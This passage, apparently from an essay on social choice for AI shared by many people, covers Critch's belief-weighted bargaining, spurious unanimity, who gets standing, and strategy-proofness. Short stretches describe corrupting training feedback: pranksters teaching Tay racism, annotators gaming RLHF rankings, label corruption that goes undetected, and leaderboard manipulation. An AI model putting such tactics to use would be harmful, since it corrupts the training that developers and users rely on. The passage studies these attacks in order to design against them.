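Suppose Ann and Ben start with equal weights and the cake is red. Ann gave this a probability of 0.9 and Ben gave it 0.1, so their weights are now 9 to 1. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, giving Ann the whole cake scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Ben scores 3, so the robot gives it to Ann. If they had disagreed less, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio would have been only 1.5 to 1 and the robot would have split the cake. Both would have preferred this, since each would have expected only 18 from the bet, compared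 with 20 from splitting.

The proof has two steps. First, the AI can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can deliver form a convex region, which means every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. Second, each person's expected utility is an average over the possible observations, weighted by the probabilities that person gives them. The sum therefore splits into one part for each observation, and the AI can maximise each part separately. The part for red is the formula above with *o* = red.

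If Ann and Ben share beliefs, *P*ₐ(*o*) and *P*ᵦ(*o*) are equal and don't affect the choice, which leaves Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) restate the theorem and apply it to contracts and treaties as well as robots. They compare an AI of this kind to someone who settles bets. When two people bet on the year Michael Jackson was born, a fact that previously affected nobody's plans decides who gets the money.

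The weights change in the same way as the probabilities of two rival hypotheses. The AI acts as if it were gathering evidence about which person is right about both the world and what is worth pursuing. Critch calls this a fiction, since the colour of a cake is no evidence about whose wishes matter more. Like Harsanyi's theorem, Critch's does not specify the starting weights.

### Accepting the bet and losing it

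The case for shifting the weights is that Ann and Ben would both choose it. Critch argues that they must agree to it or give up gains that both expect. He is especially concerned about countries that might share a powerful AI. If each country expects less from a shared system than from one of its own, they may race each other instead, which would leave less time to make either system safe.

The rule also doesn't make people take gambles they dislike. If half a cake were worth 28 to each of them instead of 20, both would turn down the bet, and the robot would split the cake whatever its colour.

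But Pareto optimality here concerns only what people expect before the AI starts. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows the rule and observed what happened after it started. The agent moved around a grid with two goals. One person, say Ann, wanted it to reach the first goal and believed every move would succeed. Ben wanted it to reach the second and believed a fifth of its moves would slip to a neighbouring square.

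When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for Ben's goal but turned towards Ann's after eight moves. Each success multiplied Ann's weight relative to Ben's by 1/0.8, so eight successes raised it about sixfold. Desai and colleagues estimated the reward Ben could still expect, according to his own beliefs, at each point on the way, and found that it fell sharply once the agent turned. When they put the agent in a world where moves could slip, the first move slipped. Ann had given a slip a probability of 0, so her weight dropped to 0, and no later observation could restore it.

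Desai and colleagues warn that people who are losing may be tempted to end the cooperation. An AI that keeps to the agreed policy could prevent this, as in the two-day example, but Ben could still complain about the result. He may have reasoned carefully and been unlucky, and being wrong about the facts doesn't reduce his needs. Over many decisions, weight would also tend to shift from people with poor information to people with good information, who are often better off already.

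The losses can build up too, because a Pareto-optimal AI in effect settles every bet that both people would accept. Suppose three independent events happen, and Ann had given each a probability of 0.9 while Ben had given each 0.1. Their weights are then 729 to 1 in Ann's favour. If each person's utility is the logarithm of their share of some resource, so that having nothing would be infinitely bad, the AI divides the resource in proportion to the weights and Ben gets about 0.14 per cent. He accepted this risk because he thought all three events had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening together.

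### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Some economists deny that both people's consent justifies such a bet. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin imagines a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and visitors to end a way of life they consider backward. The others want it because they expect only a little extra trade, which will leave that way of life intact. Everyone wants the bridge, but for contradictory reasons, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity. He argues that a preference by itself gives an outside decision-maker no reason to act, so the decision-maker has to look at people's reasons, which conflict here.

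The duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) is a starker case. Each of two gentlemen gets a utility of 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel and −5 if he loses and dies. Each is at least 85 per cent sure of winning, so he expects a utility of at least 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 and wants to fight. Yet their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. The cake bet is wasteful in the same way, since it produces a total of 30 whatever the colour, compared with 40 from an even split.

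Rejecting every deal between people with different beliefs would go too far. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare a trade of apples for bananas with a bet on the price of oil. The mathematics can be identical, but a difference in tastes involves no mistake, whereas two people who give the same event different probabilities can't both be right. Gilboa et al. propose accepting a deal only if everyone prefers it and there is some single belief under which they all still would.

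The cake bet fails this test. If both people gave red the same probability *p*, Ann would prefer the bet to an even split only if *p* were above 2/3, and Ben only if it were below 1/3. An investment can pass. Suppose an inventor is 90 per cent sure that her company will make $10 million, but can't face risking the $1 million it needs. An investor who puts the chance at 30 per cent supplies the money in return for half the profit. He expects to gain about $0.8 million, and both would still want the deal if they shared either his belief or hers. Once people want a deal, an AI could apply the test using only their utility functions, without finding out exactly what they believe.

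The test seems too protective when only a cake is at stake, since adults may reasonably be free to make small bets. It is much more attractive when someone is betting their share of a powerful AI's efforts for the rest of their life.

Spurious unanimity can also affect the choice of a rule for the AI. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), two camps disagree about a proposed amendment, and each believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. Both support a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, but only because each expects to win.

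### Giving the AI one set of beliefs

An AI could avoid such bets by using a single set of beliefs for everyone, but it would have to override some unanimous preferences. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is 90 per cent and Ben thinks it is 10 per cent. Ben doesn't mind whether the AI packs Ann an umbrella, so respecting unanimity means doing what Ann prefers, which requires using her 90 per cent. When the AI decides about Ben's umbrella, it has to use his 10 per cent. An AI with only one probability of rain can't do both in every such case unless it gives Ann or Ben no weight at all.

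Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) proved general versions of this impossibility, as Nakamura (2025) recounts in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* Either no AI can both maximise expected utility with one set of beliefs and respect every unanimous preference, or any AI that does so must let one person dictate its beliefs or its values. Critch's AI avoids this result because it uses different probabilities for different people.

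Allowing beliefs to be less precise helps only a little. If each person has a range of probabilities they find plausible, the AI can give everyone some weight as long as the ranges overlap. But Nakamura shows that if people find some probabilities more plausible than others, the AI must ignore someone unless there is a probability that everyone finds most plausible. If Ann's best estimate is 60 per cent and Ben's is 59, the AI can't respect every unanimous preference and still give them both weight.

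In the paper that discusses the duel, Gilboa and colleagues respond by weakening the unanimity condition. They require the AI to follow unanimous preferences only between gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that the AI's utility function is then a weighted sum of people's utility functions, and its probabilities are weighted averages of people's probabilities. With equal weights, the robot assigns equal probabilities to red and green and splits the cake.

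This prevents the duel, but it can also overrule Ann in her own affairs. Suppose staying dry in the rain is worth 10 to her and carrying an umbrella lowers her utility by 6. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain, so she expects a benefit of 9 from the umbrella and wants to take it. The AI uses a 50 per cent chance, which reduces the expected benefit to 5, so it leaves the umbrella at home. Relying on averages therefore makes more sense for decisions that pit people against each other than for decisions that concern only one person.

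Even people with the same beliefs can agree for contradictory reasons if those beliefs are vague. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025), two politicians consider a reform whose effects depend on an event. Both find any probability from 20 to 80 per cent plausible. If the event happens, the reform gives the first politician 30 and the second −70, and if it doesn't, the figures are reversed. Without the reform, both get 0. Neither is confident that the status quo is at least as good, because the first would expect to gain from the reform if the probability were 80 per cent, and the second if it were 20. Yet the reform gives them an average of −20 whatever happens. Kurata and Nakamura conclude that shared doubts of this kind should count only when people's tastes don't conflict.

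### Sharing information first

Critch makes the demanding assumption that Ann and Ben know each other's beliefs and no longer want to change their own in response. If Ann is confident because she saw the baker buy red colouring, Ben would want to know that. Once she told him, he would probably agree with her, and they would have nothing left to bet on. Critch suggests that people might trade some of their weight for such information, but he leaves the procedure as an open problem.

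Averaging people's beliefs can give a worse answer than sharing what they know, as Mongin shows with an example. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Ann and Ben each secretly draw a ball and put it back, and the AI asks them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball answers 10 per cent, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both answer 10 per cent, the average is also 10 per cent. But an AI that understands the set-up can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even. Ann and Ben would reach the same conclusion if they heard each other's answers.

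The weakened unanimity condition has the same problem. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the condition can force a decision-maker to follow preferences that everyone would give up after pooling their information. A decision-maker who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would also know enough to pool the information for them. So an AI should show Ann and Ben the relevant evidence, including its own, before it treats their disagreement as a reason to bet or to average.

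Sharing information may not bring Ann and Ben to agreement. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same probabilities, called priors, must agree if their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. If Ann and Ben still disagree after a full exchange, and both reason as the theorem assumes, they must have started from different priors. In their paper on betting, Gilboa and colleagues treat lasting disagreement as normal and cite the huge volume of trade in financial markets.

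When Ann and Ben have different priors, they have no more evidence to exchange, and each still expects future observations to prove them right. They could guarantee each other a minimum share and let the AI settle bets only with the rest. They would give up part of the gain both expect from the bets and would have to agree on the minimum, but neither could lose everything by being wrong about the facts.

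## Who gets a share, and how large

All the rules so far start from a list of people and what they want, which somebody has to draw up. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) separates three decisions: whose views count (standing), how the AI finds out what those views are (measurement), and how it combines them (aggregation). Most of the dispute so far has been about aggregation.

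Baum's example of a self-driving car shows how much the first two can matter. Driving fast saves the passengers time, while driving economically is better for almost everyone else. A car that learns only from its passengers gives nobody else standing, so it will tend to drive fast. If the passenger is an environmentalist who drives fast herself, a car that copies her driving will speed, while one that asks her how cars should drive will slow down. Both methods are easy to build, and a designer could argue that either one reveals what she really thinks.

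Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because the AI needs the answers before it can consult anybody. Baum compares this to voting on who may vote, as when men voted to give women the vote. Suppose three people share an AI and two more want to join. One of the three is in favour and two are against. The newcomers lose by 2 votes to 1 if only the original three vote, but win by 3 votes to 2 if they can vote too. Each group would vote to keep its own membership, so neither vote shows which group is the right one.

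*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) agrees that social choice seems unable to settle such questions. Baum draws the stronger conclusion that whom an AI counts may matter more than whether it combines people's values at all. An AI programmed simply to maximise welfare would face the same question of whether future generations count.

### The people alive at launch

Kosoy counts everyone who is alive when the AI is launched, and nobody else. Her reasons are that the AI has access only to existing people, so it can't reliably identify anyone else as a user, and that only existing people have to agree to the launch. People born later matter as much as the users want them to.

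The second reason, consent, doesn't quite fit the boundary because, taken strictly, it justifies shares only for people who could prevent the launch. Nobody needs a baby's consent to launch an AI, and a government that could launch one alone might not need most adults' consent either.

Later people can also get much less if their share depends on the goodwill of the living. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only people alive, eight more will live later, and the AI has 100 units of some resource to divide. Each later person's utility is the logarithm of what they receive. Ann and Ben each put 90 per cent of the weight on the logarithm of their own share and 10 per cent on the logarithm of the total left for the future. An AI that maximises the sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities gives them 45 units each and leaves 10, or 1.25 for each later person. If it maximises the sum of all ten people's utilities,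 Ann and Ben get 9 each and the later people get 10.25 each.

Counting later people directly is difficult because nobody can ask them what they want. Baum suggests that someone alive would have to speak for them, but designers would then have to choose these proxies and decide how to measure their views. The choice of whom to count can also determine who comes into existence. If most people alive now would rather stay human than become something technologically enhanced, an AI that consults only the living might never allow enhanced people to exist.

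One of Kosoy's critics also raised the problem of people who refuse to share power. Suppose 90 per cent of users would like later generations to join the bargain as equals, and 10 per cent will agree only if they keep their own share of power permanently. If the bargain is reopened each generation, and people who refuse to share receive a tenth of the remaining shareable power each time, the shareable part shrinks to 0.9 of the total, then 0.81, and so on. It is below half after seven generations and below a tenth after 22. A minority would have locked in the future, even though most people wanted it to stay open to change.

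Kosoy replied that the bargain happens only once. The original 10 per cent would keep roughly 10 per cent of the power forever, which she considers acceptable in exchange for their consent, and she doubts that any alternative avoids worse problems. The critic largely accepted this, reasoning that if everyone would agree to a better arrangement, the first bargain should already produce it. This is a good answer for the users, but it doesn't help later people, who would live under a permanent 10 per cent share that they had no part in granting.

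Giving shares only to people alive on a certain date also creates a reason to change who is alive then. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines a country building a powerful AI to serve all living humans while a rival spends its money on weapons. The rival kills everyone in the first country, and the AI then serves the rival's people. Past killings also change whose values are counted. Baum points out that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nature and future generations, those values would carry more weight in any count of the living.

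### Animals and AIs

Kosoy's boundary also excludes animals, except to the extent that users care about them. Baum considers robots that manage farm animals. If the robots learn their values only from people, they may continue the cruelty of factory farming or make it worse, because they lack even a farmhand's sympathy. If they also learn from the animals, they may find kinder methods or conclude that they should set the animals free. Animals can't answer questions about their values, but the robots could observe their behaviour or scan their brains. The designers would still have to make sweeping assumptions about what the results meant.

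AIs may one day have interests that matter morally. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that it is unclear whether present or near-term systems are conscious to any degree. They tentatively propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of whether they run on neurons or silicon and how they came to exist.

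If some AIs do count, their claims could be enormous. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life. They list several other ways digital minds might benefit more from resources than people do, such as thinking faster or feeling more intense pleasure.

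*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this list mixes up a large population that outweighs humanity with a single mind that does. The difference matters for the choice of rule because the 0-to-1 scale keeps a single mind from dominating but doesn't stop a million ordinary minds from doing so together.

### People who can copy themselves

Software is easy to copy, so an AI with a vote could soon have a million votes. So could a person who ran as software. Suppose Ann makes two copies of herself, both with her preferences, and the AI adds up everyone's utilities with equal weights. Plan X now scores 3, Z scores 2.9 and Y scores 1, so the AI switches from Z to X and Ben gets nothing.

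Ben loses utility more slowly under Nash's rule. His expected utility falls from 0.5 to 0.33 when Ann makes one copy and to 0.25 when she makes two. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't change, because Ann's copies get the same fraction of their best possible gain as she does. But for the same reason, each of a thousand different people who all wanted what Ann wants would get no more than she does alone.

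Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds. They suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies, even though the copies have the same moral status as anyone else. Baum is uneasy about denying AIs the vote merely because they would win, which he compares to the white minority's exclusion of the black majority in apartheid South Africa. But he recognises that letting them vote could give them control of everything.

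Another idea, from online discussions, is to make copies share the original's vote. Nobody could then gain votes by copying themselves just before an election and merging again afterwards. This works well while the copies remain alike. But if Ann doubled ten times, each of the 1,024 Anns would have less than a thousandth of a vote. If they later came to want different things, each would be a separate person with almost no say. Restoring their votes once they differ would reward Ann for making copies that differ slightly. Kosoy's boundary avoids the problem after the launch, since later copies are not users, but Ann could still make copies beforehand.

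### Equal weights, bargaining power and contribution

Once the list of members is complete, someone has to decide how much each member counts. Suppose Ann can earn $100 a day alone and $240 with an AI worker that has its own interests. The AI earns nothing without her. Cleo is also a member but is too ill to work.

| Basis for the shares | Ann | AI worker | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | $80 | $80 | $80 |
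| Bargaining power, if the AI can't refuse to work | $240 | $0 | $0 |
| Bargaining power, if the AI can refuse | $170 | $70 | $0 |
| Contribution (Shapley value) | $170 | $70 | $0 |

Neither contribution nor bargaining power gives Cleo a share. The two bases give the same result here only if the AI can withhold its work. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that successfully aligned AIs may be owed compensation for the great benefit they bring to others. This claim is based on contribution, and it is most needed when an AI has no power to bargain.

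Equal weights protect Cleo, but Shulman and Bostrom find several faults with them. A rule based only on the structure of preferences may give a thermostat the same weight as a person. Suppose Y is the only plan that keeps Ben's house at the temperature set on his thermostat. On the 0-to-1 scale, Y scores 1 for the thermostat, while X and Z score 0. The total for Y rises to 2, against 1.1 for Z, so the AI chooses Y instead. To prevent this, someone must judge how complex a mind has to be before it counts fully.

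Equal weights may also fail to win the consent of people with good alternatives. If Ben could secure 0.4 without Ann, he would refuse plan Z, which gives him only 0.2, and Ann would be left with nothing. Under Nash's rule, which takes his alternative into account, Ben would get 0.7 and Ann about 0.34. So Ann does better under a rule that favours Ben because of his alternative than under an equal rule that he rejects.

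This argument is strong when Ben really can leave. It gives no reason to favour powerful people whose cooperation nobody needs, or to help people who have no power. Shulman and Bostrom say that weights based on bargaining come perilously close to "might makes right", and that such weights offer no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar complaint about animals, which would get little from a bargain because they can do people little harm.

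The law doesn't require equality either. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty of loyalty to the people they act for, such as a trustee or company director. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) explains that a fiduciary with several beneficiaries must be impartial but may still weigh their interests differently, as directors do with different classes of shareholders. The law forbids weights that reflect favouritism or the fiduciary's own interests, and the purpose of the relationship helps guide the choice. This is useful for an AI with a narrow job, such as managing a trust, but an AI that served everybody for every purpose would have no specific purpose to guide its weights.

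### When caring about others costs influence

Even equal weights may not treat people equally if some of them care about others. Suppose Ann and Ben are to divide ten hours of the AI's time, each hour is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and without a deal neither gets any. If both are selfish, Nash's rule gives them five hours each. Now suppose Ann comes to care about Ben, so that an hour for him is worth 0.5 to her. If she gets *a* hours, the product of their gains is

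(*a* + 0.5(10 − *a*)) × (10 − *a*) = 0.5 × (100 − *a*²)

This is largest when *a* is 0, so Ben gets all ten hours. Adding up their utilities with equal weights also gives Ben all ten hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ann three hours and twenty minutes.

Demski's own example has five siblings. Four of them count each other sibling's utility at 0.1 of their own, and the fifth, Primus, counts it at 0.2. An AI that adds up all five utilities counts each person's private wishes once directly, and again through everyone who cares about that person. If *w* is the resulting weight of an ordinary sibling's private wishes and *v* is the weight of Primus's, then

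*v* = 1 + 0.4*w* and *w* = 1 + 0.2*v* + 0.3*w*

This makes *v* about 1.77 and *w* about 1.94, so Primus counts for about 8 per cent less than the others because he cares more. Demski considers this unfair and worries that it rewards selfishness.

A commenter replied that this is how things should be, because Primus is partly satisfied whenever the AI helps his siblings and so needs less help himself. Ann likewise still has a utility of 5 when Ben gets all ten hours, but an even split would give her 7.5. The reply explains why she minds less than a selfish person would, but not why the AI should give away more of her time than she would choose to.

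Demski suggests that people's concern for each other should cover only private wishes, so that helping a friend doesn't extend to helping the friend's friends. The commenter objected that someone who respects a friend's preferences should respect the friend's concern for others too. The change also does little for Primus when an AI adds up everyone's utility, because his private wishes would still count for about 7 per cent less. Kosoy's two-stage bargain works better for Ann. The first stage leaves out her concern for Ben and gives each of them five hours. In the second stage, she could give him some of her hours, but she keeps them because she values them more than his.

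### The advantage of joining late

The order in which people join can also matter. Demski imagines a coalition that admits members one at a time and averages its current utility function with each newcomer's. If Ann and Ben start with half the weight each, Cleo gets half when she joins, and they drop to a quarter each. When a fourth person, Eve, joins, she gets half, leaving Cleo with a quarter and Ann and Ben with an eighth each, so everyone would rather join last.

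The coalition can avoid this by taking a fresh average whenever someone joins, which gives each of the four a quarter. Existing members then have a reason to keep newcomers out, since Eve's arrival reduces everyone else's weight from a third to a quarter. A fresh average also still penalises people who adopted the group's values early. Suppose Ann already gives her own wishes and Ben's equal weight before they form a coalition, while Ben cares only about his own. Averaging their utility functions gives Ann's wishes a weight of 1/4 and Ben's 3/4.

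The commenter thought this outcome was right if Ann values Ben's wishes for their own sake. If she adopted them only to make cooperation easier, the AI should use the values she would hold after careful reflection, which mostly shouldn't depend on when she joined. On this view, the AI has to find out why Ann cares about Ben, and she has an incentive to give whichever answer earns her more weight.

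## Whether people would report their preferences truthfully

Ann has an incentive to misdescribe her motives, and people who share an AI have a similar incentive to lie about almost anything it might ask them. One of several users can make the AI serve her more and the others less by lying about what she wants, whereas a sole user who lies only gets worse service.

Suppose the AI follows Nash's rule, which maximises the product of Ann's and Ben's gains, and Ben says that Z is worth 0.12 to him when it is really worth 0.2. The AI lowers the chance of Z from 62.5 per cent to about 57 per cent and raises the chance of Y, his favourite. Ben's true expected utility rises from 0.5 to about 0.545, while Ann's falls from 0.5625 to about 0.511. The same lie also raises Ben's true expected utility under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 0.529 to 0.551.

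If Ben understates too much and reports less than 0.1, the AI rules out Z as wasteful and tosses a coin between X and Y, which gives him 0.5. He would also have got 0.5 by being honest, so he loses nothing by understating.

Ben gains more under the plain sum. If he reports 0.05 for Z, its total drops from 1.1 to 0.95, and X and Y tie at 1. If the AI breaks the tie with a coin toss, Ben's expected utility rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and Ann's falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If Ann expects this, she can claim that Z is as good as X for her, which raises Z's total to 1.05, so it wins again. Ben can then report 0 for Z. All three plans now total 1, so the AI can't determine which is best from the totals. If it picks one at random, neither Ann nor Ben can do better by changing only their own report.

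### Rules that give nobody a reason to lie

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. A majority vote between two options has this property, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. With three options, a voter whose favourite has no chance of winning may do better by voting for their second choice.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if any of three or more options can win, people may have any preferences, and the voting rule doesn't use chance, then only a dictatorship is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. As Fickinger and colleagues state it, a strategy-proof rule must amount to a random draw between procedures that either have only two possible outcomes or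 let one person choose from a fixed menu of lotteries, with no influence from anyone else.

The most familiar rule of this type is random dictatorship, in which the AI does what one randomly drawn person likes best. Lying can't help you, because your answer matters only if the AI draws your name, and then you get what you asked for. Ann and Ben would tell the truth about their favourite plans, but they would get the inefficient coin toss between X and Y.

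### Charging people for their influence

These theorems assume that the AI can't charge anyone. The usual remedy in economics is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss their preferences impose on everyone else.

Suppose the utilities in the example are thousands of dollars. The AI picks Z, which has the largest total. Without Ann it would have picked Y, so her presence lowers Ben's benefit from $1,000 to $200, and she pays the $800 difference. Ben's presence lowers Ann's benefit from $1,000 to $900, so he pays $100. Each is $100 better off after paying. If Ben instead reports that Z is worth only $50 to him, X and Y tie for the largest total. He gets nothing and pays nothing if the AI picks X, and gets $1,000 and pays $1,000 if it picks Y, so either way the lie costs him the $100 he would have gained by reporting truthfully.

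In general, Ben pays a fixed amount minus Ann's reported benefit from the chosen plan, so after paying he is left with the total benefit minus the fixed amount. He wants the AI to make that total as large as possible, and it does so if he tells the truth.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies the idea to systems that learn from people's comparisons. But the payments can be large. Ann and Ben pay $900 of the $1,100 they gain from Z, and a refund that depended on their own reports could restore the incentive to lie. The mechanism also treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, which favours the rich, and it needs people who can afford to pay. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) say in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such payments are often impractical. Kosoy doubts that money would help divide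 the efforts of an AI powerful enough to reshape the world.

Engineers can also train a neural network to choose outcomes and payments, penalising it for the most that anyone could gain by lying. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training has to include a search for profitable lies, and a weak search misses some of them. The network then appears to reward honesty, but someone who searches harder, as a user with their own AI probably would, could still find a way to gain by lying.

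### Demonstrations that cost something

People are less tempted to lie about their preferences if they have to give something up to do it. Fickinger and colleagues study this in a model where several people each perform a task while a robot watches. The robot infers their preferences from their actions, then acts to maximise the sum of their utilities.

If people care only about what the robot does after the demonstrations, Gibbard's theorem applies and they have reason to mislead the robot. A common learning method makes the robot match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose Ann wants a room at 22 degrees and Ben demonstrates 18. Ann can set the thermostat to 26, and the robot will settle on 22. Fickinger and colleagues wrote an algorithm that quickly finds the best misleading demonstration, so the difficulty of finding one offers little protection.

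But Ann has to sit in a room at 26 degrees while she demonstrates. Suppose utilities are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, and people care β times as much about the direct results of their own actions as about the results of the robot's. If Ann demonstrates anything other than her favourite, she loses at least β and can gain at most *M* from the robot. So if β is greater than *M*, she does best to be honest.

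This condition is demanding. If *M* is 10, people's own work has to matter to them more than ten times as much as everything the robot does later. That might hold for a robot that helps with the last of the day's chores, but not for a powerful AI that will affect the rest of their lives.

Even a smaller penalty for lying reduces the number of cases where lying helps. Suppose Ann votes with two other people on three options, the AI breaks ties at random, and her utilities add up to 1. If the others have each voted for a different one of her two less preferred options, an honest vote creates a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice would make it win, so she will lie if that option is worth more than 1/3 to her. Now suppose she also gets the option she votes for, whatever the AI chooses, and that this matters as much to her as the AI's choice. Lying then benefits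 her only if twice the utility of her second choice is more than the utility of her favourite plus 1/3. The share of possible utility functions for which she can benefit from lying falls from a third to a ninth.

People lose almost nothing by lying online. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from other users. Pranksters took less than 24 hours to teach it to make racist comments.

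### Manipulating human feedback

Annotators who compare responses for RLHF may care how the finished model behaves. In the earlier example, six annotators ranked three responses A, B, C and four ranked them B, C, A. The Borda rule put B first. If the six pretend to prefer C to B, B's score falls from 14 to 8, C's rises from 4 to 10, and A wins with 12.

Even when an AI learns a separate reward for each person, someone can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show how to manipulate the method of Zhong and colleagues, which can add up such rewards. In a version of their example, Ann cares only about a response's clarity, and Ben only about its humour. One response scores 1/2 on both, and another scores 3/4 for clarity and 0 for humour. If both people are honest, the AI picks the first, which has a total of 1. But if Ann claims to dislike humour as much as she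 likes clarity, her reported dislike cancels Ben's preference. The AI then picks the second, so Ann's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and Ben's falls from 1/2 to 0.

In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the result almost as bad as possible by exaggerating her preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. The other annotators' honest answers do little to offset the exaggeration.

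Ordinary damage to the data seems to do less harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupted before the reward signal fell by half. However, the standard measure of a reward model's accuracy barely changed, so developers who relied on it might not notice an attack. People may also be able to manipulate the results without lying about what they prefer. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), a model could rise by as many as 14 places in a ranking built from comparisons when manipulators concentrated on selected categories of prompt.

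Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* annotators, any strategy-proof method can deliver as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average utility, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose each of ten people has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that person and 0 to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to everyone. Random dictatorship is strategy-proof, but it always picks somebody's favourite, so the average utility is 0.1 instead of 0.9.

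The paper then proposes a method that is nearly strategy-proof under extra assumptions. It estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature of a response, and uses the median weight for each feature. If five annotators give politeness weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3. The annotator who gave 5 could claim 500 without changing the median, whereas the average would rise from 3 to 102. She could move the median only by reporting a weight below 3, which would lower it when she wants it higher.

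Because the weights are estimated with some error, an annotator may still gain by lying, but the upper bound on that gain halves when each annotator makes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must cover the range of things the AI could do, and the AI must be able to change each feature without affecting the others, which Ann and Ben's three plans don't allow.

The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If 60 per cent of users slightly like jokes and 40 per cent hate them, the AI will tell jokes. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best possible average utility as the numbers of annotators and comparisons increase, but their proof relies on the median being close to the average in a large group, which isn't the case in the jokes example.

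Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's preferences to measure how much utility random dictatorship loses compared with the policy that maximises total utility. They expressed the loss as a percentage of that policy's improvement over choosing at random. It was 15.7 per cent for kidney allocation, 26 per cent for responses from language models, 31 per cent for food donations and 41.8 per cent for trolley problems. The loss was smaller where people agreed more. In theory, it has no limit, because a large majority with weak preferences can outweigh a few people with a great deal at stake.

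Wojtowicz and colleagues also identify conditions under which RLHF is strategy-proof. Annotators must answer without random mistakes, the mix of questions must be the same in use as in training, and the model must choose responses at random with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. Under these conditions, the model affects people's welfare as if it drew a random annotator for each question and followed that person's choice, so a false answer can only make the model less likely to do what the annotator wants. But developers usually train models to produce high-reward responses, so a model may always choose a response whose predicted reward is only slightly higher, and the guarantee no longer holds.

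### A lawyer for every user

Kosoy has suggested giving each user a virtual AI lawyer, which would find out what its client wants and then submit whatever report served the client best. People would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and skilled negotiators would have no advantage. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, which concerns rules under which honesty is best whatever other people do. Honesty towards the lawyer is best here only because the lawyer will misreport the client's preferences when that helps the client.

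The lawyers would still have reason to lie to the bargaining system. One reader pointed out that a lawyer could claim that some deals are worse for its client than no agreement, even though the client would accept them. If the system believes this, it rules out those deals and has to offer the client something better. But if several lawyers do this, they may rule out every deal. Each lawyer accepts some risk of failure to get a better deal, so the reader concluded that the probability of failure can't be zero. If the fallback is a world in which everyone is dead, as Kosoy once suggested, even a small probability is alarming.

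Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing ten hours of an AI's time, and each has a minimum below which they would prefer no deal. Each lawyer knows only its own client's minimum, and the other client's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 hours. Under Nash's rule, each client gets the minimum their lawyer claims, plus half of any hours left over. A lawyer that raises its claim by an hour therefore gains half an hour for its client, provided there is still a deal.

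In one equilibrium, each lawyer claims 2.5 hours plus two-thirds of its client's true minimum. If Ann would accept 3 hours and Ben 6, a deal is possible with an hour to spare. But their lawyers claim 4.5 and 6.5, which add up to 11, more than the 10 hours available, so the talks fail. The lawyers reach a deal only if the true minimums add up to 7.5 or less, and about 44 per cent of the deals that would have benefited both people are never made.

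The reader's conclusion depends on the lawyers being uncertain about each other's clients, because they could avoid these failures if they knew those clients perfectly. The reader added that if the real consequence of failure were milder than death, and the lawyers knew this, they would lie more and the talks would fail more often. Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution.

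### Checking reports against other evidence

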